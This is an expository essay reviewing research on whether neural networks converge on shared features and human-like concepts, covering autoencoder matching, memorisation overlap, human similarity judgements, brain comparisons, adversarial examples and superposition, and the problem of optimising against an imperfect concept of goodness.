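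So rare features can fail to match even within a single network. Suppose frequent entries have a match rate of 90% within a network and 72% between networks, while rare entries have rates of 20% and 14%. Frequent entries match about five times as often between networks, but dividing each between-network rate by its within-network rate gives an estimate that the networks share 80% of their frequent features and 70% of their rare ones. Without a within-network baseline for each frequency, a low match rate for rare features is weak evidence that networks have memorised different things.

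Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features matched between two models have similar relationships to one another in each model. They matched sparse autoencoder features by activation in pairs of models such as Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, or the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They then compared the geometry of the matched features, for example by checking whether features close together in one model were also close in the other. Similarity in the middle layers was high compared with random pairings.

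This suggests that models partly share both the content and the arrangement of their features. However, Lan and colleagues kept only pairs of features whose most activating tokens had at least one word in common, and they removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing. Their result therefore concerns features that already have a plausible counterpart, and it can't show how many features have none. Many of their comparisons were also between closely related models.

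### Training one dictionary on several models

A crosscoder is a single autoencoder for several models, so researchers don't have to match separate dictionaries after training. It combines the models' activations on the same token into one list of active entries, then reconstructs each model's activations from that list using a separate set of directions for each model. Researchers classify an entry as shared or specific by comparing the sizes of its directions in the different models, as *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes.

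The method can also produce false differences. Many autoencoders use an L1 penalty, which discourages activity in proportion to its strength. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that this penalty can make shared features appear specific to one model, and instead uses a crosscoder that limits the number of active entries. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, trains a null crosscoder to estimate how many specific entries the method produces by itself. It accepts a difference only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific entries as the null one.

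Ognev and colleagues designed their dictionary to be shared from the start. All four models use the same 32,768 entries, but each has its own encoder and decoder. During training, all four models jointly determine which entries are active about half the time, and one randomly selected model determines them for all four the rest of the time. The loss also penalises errors in reconstructing one model's activations from another's.

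After training, each model could have a different set of 128 active dictionary entries for each token. On average, 59 entries were active in all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The median correlation between models in an entry's activation strength was 0.79. Only 24 entries, or 0.07% of the dictionary, clearly responded in just one model.

Much of this agreement could result from how the shared dictionary was trained. The dictionary has limited space, so it is likely to omit a feature that only one model has in favour of features that help reconstruct all four. The shared dictionary explained about 80% of the variance in the activations, only slightly less than the 83% explained by separate autoencoders. But thousands of rare features could together account for very little variance, so this small difference does not establish that unshared features are few.

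Better evidence comes from testing the dictionary on models that weren't used to build it. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three of the four models and froze it, then trained only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average across the four choices of excluded model, the frozen dictionary explained about 98% as much variance as the excluded model's own autoencoder. The dictionary seems to have captured features that are also useful for models it wasn't trained on.

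Some of those features were fairly rare. One entry responded to the word "free" about 50 times per 100,000 tokens, and its 15 strongest activations occurred at the same places in the text in all four models. But rare entries also accounted for most of the disagreement. The 925 entries with almost no correlation between models activated a median of 76 times per 300,000 tokens, compared with 1,359 for entries with correlations above 0.5.

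Models may also use a shared feature differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how entries affected each model's output, and the scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

Like alignment scores, dictionaries of this kind provide almost no evidence about memorised passages. Suppose a 50-token passage appears ten times in a training set of a trillion tokens. Its tokens make up one in two billion, so they occur a million times less often than the entry for "free" activates. Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary on about 4 million positions in web text, a sample very unlikely to include the passage. Even if the sample did include it, reconstructing it would barely reduce the loss.

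### Translating without paired examples

Another approach tests whether two representations share enough structure to translate between them. An embedding model turns a whole text into a list of numbers. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

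Unpaired translation resembles solving a substitution cipher without knowing any of the message. A codebreaker can match symbols to letters because letters form similar patterns in most English texts. Likewise, unpaired translation relies on both sets of embeddings having a similar overall shape. Jha and colleagues report that the translations had high cosine similarity across models with different architectures, sizes and training data.

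The method is strong evidence of shared structure, since nobody gave the system the correspondences in advance. But it could work on common features alone. Jha and colleagues found that someone with only a database of embeddings could use it to classify the underlying documents and infer some of their attributes. Those tasks require information about a document's subject, which a model can have without having memorised the wording.

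### Whether networks memorise the same text

Researchers can compare what networks have memorised without identifying any features, by testing what text each network can reproduce. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) further trained pretrained language models on a million passages of web text. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

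| Models compared | Overlap in memorised passages |
| --- | --- |
| Three runs of Pythia 1.4B with different seeds | A core set recurred in every run |
| Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B | The larger model memorised 96% of the smaller one's passages |
| Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 12B | The larger model memorised about 80% of the smaller one's passages |
| Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 | None |

Models in the same family memorised many of the same passages. The dataset contained no duplicate passages, so repetition within it doesn't explain the overlap. The shared passages were unusually easy to compress and predict, which suggests how general features could lead to shared memorisation. If general knowledge makes most of a passage predictable, the network has few bits left to store, so networks with similar general features may be able to memorise the same passages using little capacity.

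The lack of overlap in what the families memorised seems to support the opposite conclusion. Borkar and colleagues attribute it to differences in how the architectures process text, including how they split it into tokens. The three families largely matched on which passages were compressible, but each was poor at predicting the passages that another had memorised.

However, zero overlap is less than chance would produce. Out of a million passages, the smaller OLMo 2 model memorised about 4,000 and the smaller Qwen3 model about 8,600. If they had memorised passages independently, they would have about 34 in common. Since both favour compressible text, we would expect even more. The comparison may have excluded passages that both models had memorised. For example, 50 tokens can cover different stretches of text in different model families, so the models may not have been tested on the same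 words. The result is therefore weak evidence that different families memorise different things.

Shared training data may also explain some of the agreement within families. All the Pythia models had previously trained on the same corpus, the Pile, which could have made the same new passages easy for them to learn.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) repeated pretraining on the same data, from which the researchers had removed certain passages. Each run produced a model that could still complete some of the removed passages exactly. The set of completed passages differed between runs, though the sets were similar in size and shared a common core. Because these passages had been removed from the training data, an exact completion doesn't prove that a model memorised that passage.

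*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) ranked a text classifier's training examples by how strongly training on each one influenced the model's prediction for that same example. The rankings from three seeds agreed much more closely, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. This is evidence that the data can determine which examples need memorising, at least when the model and dataset stay the same.

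### Repetition in different training sets

According to the objection from superposition, memorised features are accidents of one training set. This is least convincing for passages that networks memorise because they appear many times. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, concludes from earlier work that word-for-word memorisation requires substantial repetition. It adds that what looks like memorisation after a single appearance is often reconstruction of a template or common pattern.

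*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that 94% of the sequences memorised by a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters occurred at least once in every 5 million examples. At that frequency, a random sample of 100 million examples would contain about 20 copies of a sequence, so two networks trained on separate samples of this size would almost certainly both encounter it.

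Differences between data sources matter more. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied 20 models from six families and found that the share of training sequences memorised varied up to 100-fold. They attribute this largely to the training corpora. Structured text, such as code and mathematical expressions, made up 75% of what Pythia 1B memorised but only 45% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

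Chen and colleagues also identified which attention heads (components that move information between tokens) mattered most for recitation. The distribution of these heads across layers was consistent within a model family but differed between families. Two families may therefore recite the same text using differently arranged components.

Two networks trained on the same corpus can converge by memorising the same text, such as the Gettysburg Address, without learning a natural abstraction. A good matching method would still pair their features for that text, so counting matched features can overstate the evidence for natural abstractions. Researchers would need to check which features still match after training the networks on different sources.

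### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment seems to have tested whether capacity pressure makes networks share more features after controlling for memorised content and autoencoder variation. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs at each of five model sizes, with different seeds and data orders. Researchers could use these models to measure how often rare features and memorised passages recur between runs. But all the runs use the same corpus, so the networks might match well even if they were full of memorised features.

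A more decisive experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Divide a deduplicated corpus into two halves that share no passages, and train several networks on each.
2. Add invented passages to the training data, each repeated a known number of times. Put some in both halves and others in only one.
3. Vary the number of parameters while keeping the width fixed, and then vary the width while keeping the number of parameters fixed.
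4. Train several autoencoders on each network, using text that includes the invented passages often enough for the dictionaries to represent them.
5. Match entries by their activations and correct for disagreement within each network, separately for frequent and rare entries.

The passages added to both halves would test the method. If the method can't match features for passages that both networks can reproduce verbatim, a low match rate for other rare features would not be evidence that the networks differ.

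If the argument from scarcity is right, networks with fewer parameters should lose features for the passages found in only one half, and the corrected share of features that match between the halves should rise. If the objection is right, the networks should keep many of those features in overlapping directions, and the share should stay the same or fall. Varying the width while holding the number of parameters fixed would show whether superposition lets a narrow network keep those features when it has enough parameters to store them.

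## Whether AI concepts will match human ones

Even if networks trained on two halves of a corpus shared almost all their features, people might not have those features. The networks would have a common design, similar data and the same goal of predicting text, while people learn from different experiences and for different purposes. Under the convergent abstraction hypothesis, agreement among such networks is unsurprising and provides little evidence about whether their features match ours.

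### Four kinds of match

The claim that a network has the human concept of a dog could mean any of four things:

- Computable: some function of the network's activations gives the right answer about whether a dog is present, however complicated that function is.
- Readable: a simple function of the activations, such as a linear readout, gives the answer.
- Shared in judgement: the network and people agree about unfamiliar cases, such as a breed that the network has never seen.
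- Used: the network's behaviour depends on the concept, so changing the concept's value in the activations changes what the network does.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, some of which roughly correspond to a feature being computable, readable or used. None of the levels involves people, so agreement with human judgement needs separate evidence.

A network can represent a concept in a form that is hard to read. Shi and colleagues calculate that when two features are stored in opposite directions along one line, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance. A readout with a ReLU explains about 95% if each feature is present on one input in twenty. A researcher who tried only linear readouts would greatly underestimate what the network represents.

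Memorisation in superposition hardly affects whether human concepts can be computed from a network's internal state. In the network that numbered its 10,000 photographs, each photograph's number still determined its species, and superposition destroys information only when features cancel completely. Memorisation in superposition is more likely to make the concepts hard to read, because interference disturbs simple readouts and a table of memorised cases may contain no short rule.

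Memorisation most threatens agreement between AI and human concepts on unfamiliar cases. A network that distinguishes dogs from cats only by recognising stored photographs has no basis for judging a new one. Memorisation can also stop a network from using a concept it has. In Merullo and colleagues' image classifier, memorised random labels overrode the general features.

### Human judgements about pictures

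Psychologists often study concepts with an odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the others. Researchers can give a network the same task by calculating how similar its activations are for each pair of pictures. They then treat the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out.

Guessing matches a person's choice a third of the time. People disagree with one another, so a perfect score is impossible. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the best achievable accuracy at about 67% on THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object.

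*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared 4.7 million human choices with 20 million choices by VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The researchers looked for a small set of dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", that would predict the choices. They found 68 for people and 70 for the network. The two resulting tables of object similarities had a correlation of 0.55.

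Two experts then judged whether each dimension mainly concerned meaning or appearance, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning. Far more of VGG-16's dimensions concerned appearance or a mixture of the two, and four other networks showed the same bias. This bias was weaker in CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text.

Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in detail. VGG-16 had a dimension for animals, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and mesh scored high. Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable fraction of cases, people and the network chose the same picture based on different dimensions, so making the same choice is weak evidence that they share a concept.

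These dimensions summarise choices, so they don't establish which features the network represents internally. The choices also depend on how strongly the activations express each feature. For example, a network might represent that a lizard is an animal but express this less strongly than the lizard's colour.

A later study supports this possibility. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fitted an affine transformation of a large vision model's activations to human choices on THINGS. Such a transformation can only recombine, rescale and shift the activations. The transformed activations matched 61.7% of choices in test data, about 85% of the way from chance to the best achievable score, so most of the information behind the human choices was already readable from the model's activations. But the researchers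 needed human data to find the transformation's weights.

They also collected judgements from 473 people on three kinds of comparison. The table shows how often, as a percentage, a model's choice matched the majority of people. The right-hand column shows how often one person matched the majority of the others.

| Comparison | Original models | After training on human-like judgements | One person |
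| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models were good at picking out the picture from a different category, but some were barely better than chance at comparing broadly different things. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. This fits the evidence that networks are more alike in which items they place close together than in how far apart they place unrelated things. It also shows that a network's larger-scale organisation may differ from people's.

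Muttenthaler and colleagues produced the improved scores by using the transformed model to label triplets of new images, then training other models to reproduce those labels. The retrained models could exceed one person's score because the majority's answer is more consistent than any individual's. Their uncertainty also became more like people's. For broad comparisons, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

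Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two language models that also accept images, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original vision models. Newer models have since superseded both. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature* in November 2025.

The retrained models also generalised better. When they had only one labelled example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. But people chose the classes and labels in those tests, so more human-like categories would help even if they were peculiar to us. The improvement therefore doesn't show that human categories follow structure that would help any learner.

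### Human judgements about words

Language models can answer such questions directly. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from models about 1,854 objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the judgements came from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are both old models now.

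Du and colleagues summarised the models' judgements in 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret, and found that objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. They concluded that the models' concepts resemble ours but are "not identical". The resemblance is hard to attribute to the structure of the world, because the models learned from vast amounts of human writing about objects. A model could reproduce how people talk about apples and hammers without arriving at those categories independently.

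If AI concepts match human ones because of language, the match should be weaker for things people rarely put into words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used about 4,442 words that people had rated on 18 scales, such as how exciting a word is, how much one experiences the thing by smell and how much one acts on it with the torso. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini for the same ratings.

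They then checked whether a model resembled individual people less than people resembled one another. They found no evidence of a shortfall in the following numbers of comparisons, each between one model and people on one scale:

| Type of scale | No evidence of a shortfall |
| --- | --- |
| Emotion, imagery and other non-bodily qualities | 16 of 28 |
| The senses | 4 of 24 |
| Bodily action | 2 of 20 |

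Models trained on images as well as text matched people better on scales related to vision. They may also have differed from the text-only models in size and training method, so vision may not be the only reason. The results suggest that a text-trained network can learn much of a concept while missing what people learn through their bodies. More capacity wouldn't supply information missing from the training data.

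Models can also agree with people on individual ratings but differ in how they relate concepts to one another. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model judgements about several kinds of sentence, including sarcasm and slang. The models' ratings matched human ratings fairly well, but their patterns of similarity among the sentences matched people's less closely than people's matched each other. The match improved for sarcasm and recent slang, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.75, but remained below the level found between people.

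Embedding models also agree only moderately with human comparisons. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), they agreed with people on about 59–64% of comparisons between images and 52–56% of comparisons between images and text. For text alone, some models agreed less than half the time. The image and text-only tests used 100 comparisons each, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. Small differences between models could therefore be due to chance.

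Tests that ask a model for ratings don't show how it produced them. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a more direct method. It gave language models examples of descriptions paired with words, took a representation of each concept from inside the model, and used the similarities between these representations to predict human choices. This can show that a human-like structure is readable from the representations, but showing that the model uses them would require an experiment that alters them.

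### Comparisons with brains

Researchers who record brain activity don't have to rely on what people say about their concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared networks with brain activity measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow. In 22 of them, researchers showed the same material to people and a network, then fitted a linear map to predict the brain's responses from the network's activations.

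López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies support the platonic representation hypothesis, but the results they describe are mixed. One group found that predictions of brain activity improved with the logarithm of model size. When Lin and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same width and design, the benefit of size shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity nearly as well as those trained on billions.

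Superposition is one reason width could matter, since linear regression predicts features in superposition better from more neurons. If brain activity depends on the same features, a wider network could predict it better without its concepts being any more human-like.

A linear map from a whole layer can also use any information that happens to vary with the brain's response. Kitchens and forests differ in colour as well as meaning, so a network that represented only colour would predict part of the difference in the brain's response to them. Du and colleagues found that their models' dimensions matched activity in brain regions that respond especially to bodies, places and faces, which suggests that the dimensions capture broad categories people's brains distinguish. But each fMRI measurement combines the activity of many neurons, so it can't show whether a brain and a network have the same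 individual features.

### Images that fool networks but not people

A network can classify ordinary images as people do and still misclassify adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to fool it. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Kulveit gives the example of a classifier that labels a photograph of an apple a toaster after a change that people can barely see. He concludes that the classifier's concept of an apple was somewhat different from ours all along.

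This conclusion depends on why the attack works. The classifier may have learned to recognise apples by patterns that predict the label well but that people don't use, in which case its features would differ in content from ours. Alternatively, it may have a feature very like our concept of an apple, and the attack may exploit interference to give a false reading. The network would then still have the concept but misapply it to that image.

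Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that interference may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Ordinary interference is small because few features are present at once and their contributions partly cancel. But an attacker can make many small changes that all push a reading in the same direction.

For example, suppose a network packs 1,001 features in random directions into 100 neurons, so that the overlap between two features averages about 0.08 in size. An attacker changes 1,000 of them by 0.0125 each, choosing increases and decreases so that every change raises the reading for the remaining feature. The reading rises by

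1,000 × 0.0125 × 0.08 = 1

which is as much as if the feature itself were present. If the attacker chose the increases and decreases at random, the reading would typically change by only about 0.04. The network's usual defence, a negative bias that removes small interference, would be enough for the random changes but not for the deliberate ones. A real attacker can alter only the image, and may not be able to control so many features separately.

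### Evidence that superposition causes the failures

Experiments on toy networks support this explanation. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. But they also noted compelling explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

Shi and colleagues describe a more detailed test by Stevinson and colleagues, who trained small networks with a linear bottleneck. The most effective small change to an input can be calculated from such a network's weights. Attacks found by ordinary search pointed in nearly the calculated direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the bottleneck was wide enough for all the directions to be at right angles, 1,000 attempted attacks failed. However, widening the bottleneck also removes the shortage of dimensions, so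 the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a narrow network without superposition.

The same experiments illustrate how networks can be similar to one another and still differ from people. An attack designed for one network worked on another as little as 5% of the time when the data only loosely constrained how features were arranged, and up to 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks into similar arrangements. Networks with similar arrangements would have very similar representations and would also share mistakes that no person would make.

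The evidence from larger networks is less consistent. If superposition makes networks vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks should reduce their number of features per neuron. In the image classifiers studied in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, this training could double the effective number of features for tasks with two classes, but reduce it by up to 60% for tasks with ten. In one deeper network, early layers lost up to half their features while later layers gained up to four times as many.

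These results contradict the view that robust networks always use less superposition. They don't rule out interference as a cause of vulnerability, because a network could add features and still arrange them to reduce harmful overlap. The effective number of features also doesn't measure overlap directly. Gorton and Lewis found that autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, but reconstruction accuracy is an equally indirect measure. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link superposition to vulnerability, but that its importance in ordinary deep networks remains unresolved.

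### Classifiers that look at several resolutions

If human and artificial concepts differ partly because of how AI systems are designed, a different design might reduce the difference. Kulveit's main example is a set of image classifiers by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. Training these classifiers combines several versions of each image at different resolutions and requires the classification to stay consistent across them.

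This should make some attacks harder. Shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height averages each block of 16 pixels, which reduces independent noise to about a quarter of its strength. A change that affects every resolution must therefore include larger patterns, which people are more likely to notice.

According to Kulveit, successful attacks on these classifiers made changes that people could understand. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white areas as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes. Kulveit infers that human-like visual concepts can arise from ordinary images, but only in learners with some constraint of this kind.

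The inference is weaker if the classifiers are less robust than they seemed. Attack methods usually follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. A defence can make the gradient uninformative without removing the network's weaknesses, and an attack designed for that defence may still find barely visible changes that fool the network. It is therefore unclear how robust these classifiers are. Recognisable attacks suggest that the networks learned some human-like patterns, but not that only those patterns affected their decisions.

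Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that training on human-like judgements improved performance by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. These photographs weren't optimised to fool the retrained models, so the gains don't show that the models would resist a deliberate attack.

### People store examples too

Memorising and having concepts may overlap even in people. According to exemplar theories of categorisation, people judge a new object by comparing it with remembered examples, rather than with a rule or an average member of the category. Psychologists disagree about how much human categorisation works this way, but the theories show how memorised cases could produce ordinary-looking concepts.

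In a simple version of Robert Nosofsky's generalised context model, the probability of putting an object x in category A is

P(A) = Σ e^(−d(x, a)) over examples a in A / Σ e^(−d(x, b)) over all stored examples b

where d is the distance between two objects. An object close to many stored dogs and few stored cats will probably count as a dog. The average dog can seem typical even if nobody has ever seen it, because it is near so many remembered dogs.

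The distance depends on the weight on each property. Suppose someone has stored one dog and one lettuce, and now sees a green lizard. The lizard differs from the dog by 3 in appearance and 1 in meaning, and from the lettuce by 1 in appearance and 4 in meaning. With a weight of 0.8 on meaning and 0.2 on appearance, the distance is 1.4 to the dog and 3.4 to the lettuce, so the probability of calling the lizard an animal is 88%. With the weights reversed, the distances are 2.6 and 1.6, and the probability falls to 27%.

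The two learners have memorised the same examples but form different categories. A network could therefore store many cases and still classify as people do, provided it compares cases in a human-like way. On this account, memorisation is less worrying than the results of Mahner and colleagues, which suggest that networks and people weigh appearance and meaning differently.

An exemplar learner still needs general features, because it can compare a new animal with a remembered one only by properties that apply to both. A table indexed by photograph number has no such properties, and the toy networks that memorised five examples mapped most new examples to the centre, where they resembled none of the five. Packed memories can support human-like categories only if the network also has general features by which to compare them.

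### Temperature, apples and moral goodness

How closely an AI's concept should match the human one depends on how often the concept recurs and how many separate parts of the data carry it. Temperature is close to an ideal case. For a simple gas at equilibrium, the average kinetic energy of any 10,000 molecules gives the temperature to within about 0.8%. A learner that has to predict how gases behave encounters this pattern constantly.

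Both the argument from scarcity and the objection from superposition are therefore compatible with a general temperature feature. They differ on whether a network short of space would drop the speeds of individual molecules or pack some of them in as well. Even if a network kept only those speeds, temperature could still be computed from the average kinetic energy. But a feature that matched the physical concept of temperature would still differ slightly from the everyday human one. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, because metal draws heat from the hand faster. Thermometer readings would not train a network to represent the metal spoon as colder.

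Apples also appear easily more than the ten or so times at which general features emerged in Jermyn's toy networks. Different parts of an apple usually have the same skin, and photographs from several angles give much of the same information about its shape. We expect any capable vision network trained on photographs of food to learn some general apple feature, whether or not it also memorises particular apples.

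The two sides differ more over a rare variety that appears in only three photographs. If limited capacity forces the network to simplify, it should treat the variety as just another apple and lose the details. If the network instead packs in memorised features, it may recognise those three photographs but fail to name the variety from a new angle. A person who has handled the fruit may do better, partly because touch, smell and taste give information that photographs don't. Adversarial images are a separate risk, because a network with a good apple feature can still misread a carefully chosen image.

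Moral goodness is a harder case because frequent discussion of a topic doesn't guarantee a single recurring variable. Writers often condemn cruelty and praise kindness, and they often agree about simple cases, where a general feature would save a great deal of space. But they disagree about other cases, and their text reflects their opinions, loyalties and manners as well as what is good. A network could predict all of this with features for what particular groups approve of.

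Commenters on Kulveit's post disagreed about whether the concept of goodness is specific to our species. One argued that human moral instincts evolved for life in large cooperative groups, so people from different cultures might share ideas of goodness that intelligent social insects would lack. Another replied that instincts determine what motivates us, which is separate from the concepts we use to classify things. People understand both selfishness and altruism, though they are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic. A network might likewise learn the human concept of goodness without human motives, in which case the concept would be readable but might not guide the network's behaviour.

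If the argument from scarcity is right, a network that learns many moral verdicts with limited capacity should form general principles that extend to new situations. If the objection is right, the network could instead combine a few broad principles with a large store of memorised verdicts. It would then agree with people about familiar dilemmas but might fail on unusual ones, where neither its principles nor its stored cases reliably guide it. Testing this would require dilemmas that don't resemble published ones, and a record of how often people agree about each.

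Training on brain recordings hasn't provided an easy way to match AI concepts to human ones. López-Cardona and colleagues describe an experiment in which Meek and colleagues fine-tuned language models on either moral reasoning or brain recordings. Neither kind of training consistently improved the models' predictions of brain activity or their performance on the task itself.

Kulveit worries that a partial match may be good enough for ordinary use but not for strong optimisation. Suppose a network's concept of goodness gives a badly inflated score to one possible action in 10,000. Someone who asks it about a single ordinary action will almost never notice. A system that searches a million such actions for the highest score will encounter about 100 of these errors, and will probably choose one of them if they score above every genuinely good action. The error rate is the same in both cases,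 but the search selects for errors. A test on typical moral questions could therefore show excellent agreement between the network and people, yet miss the errors that such a search would select.
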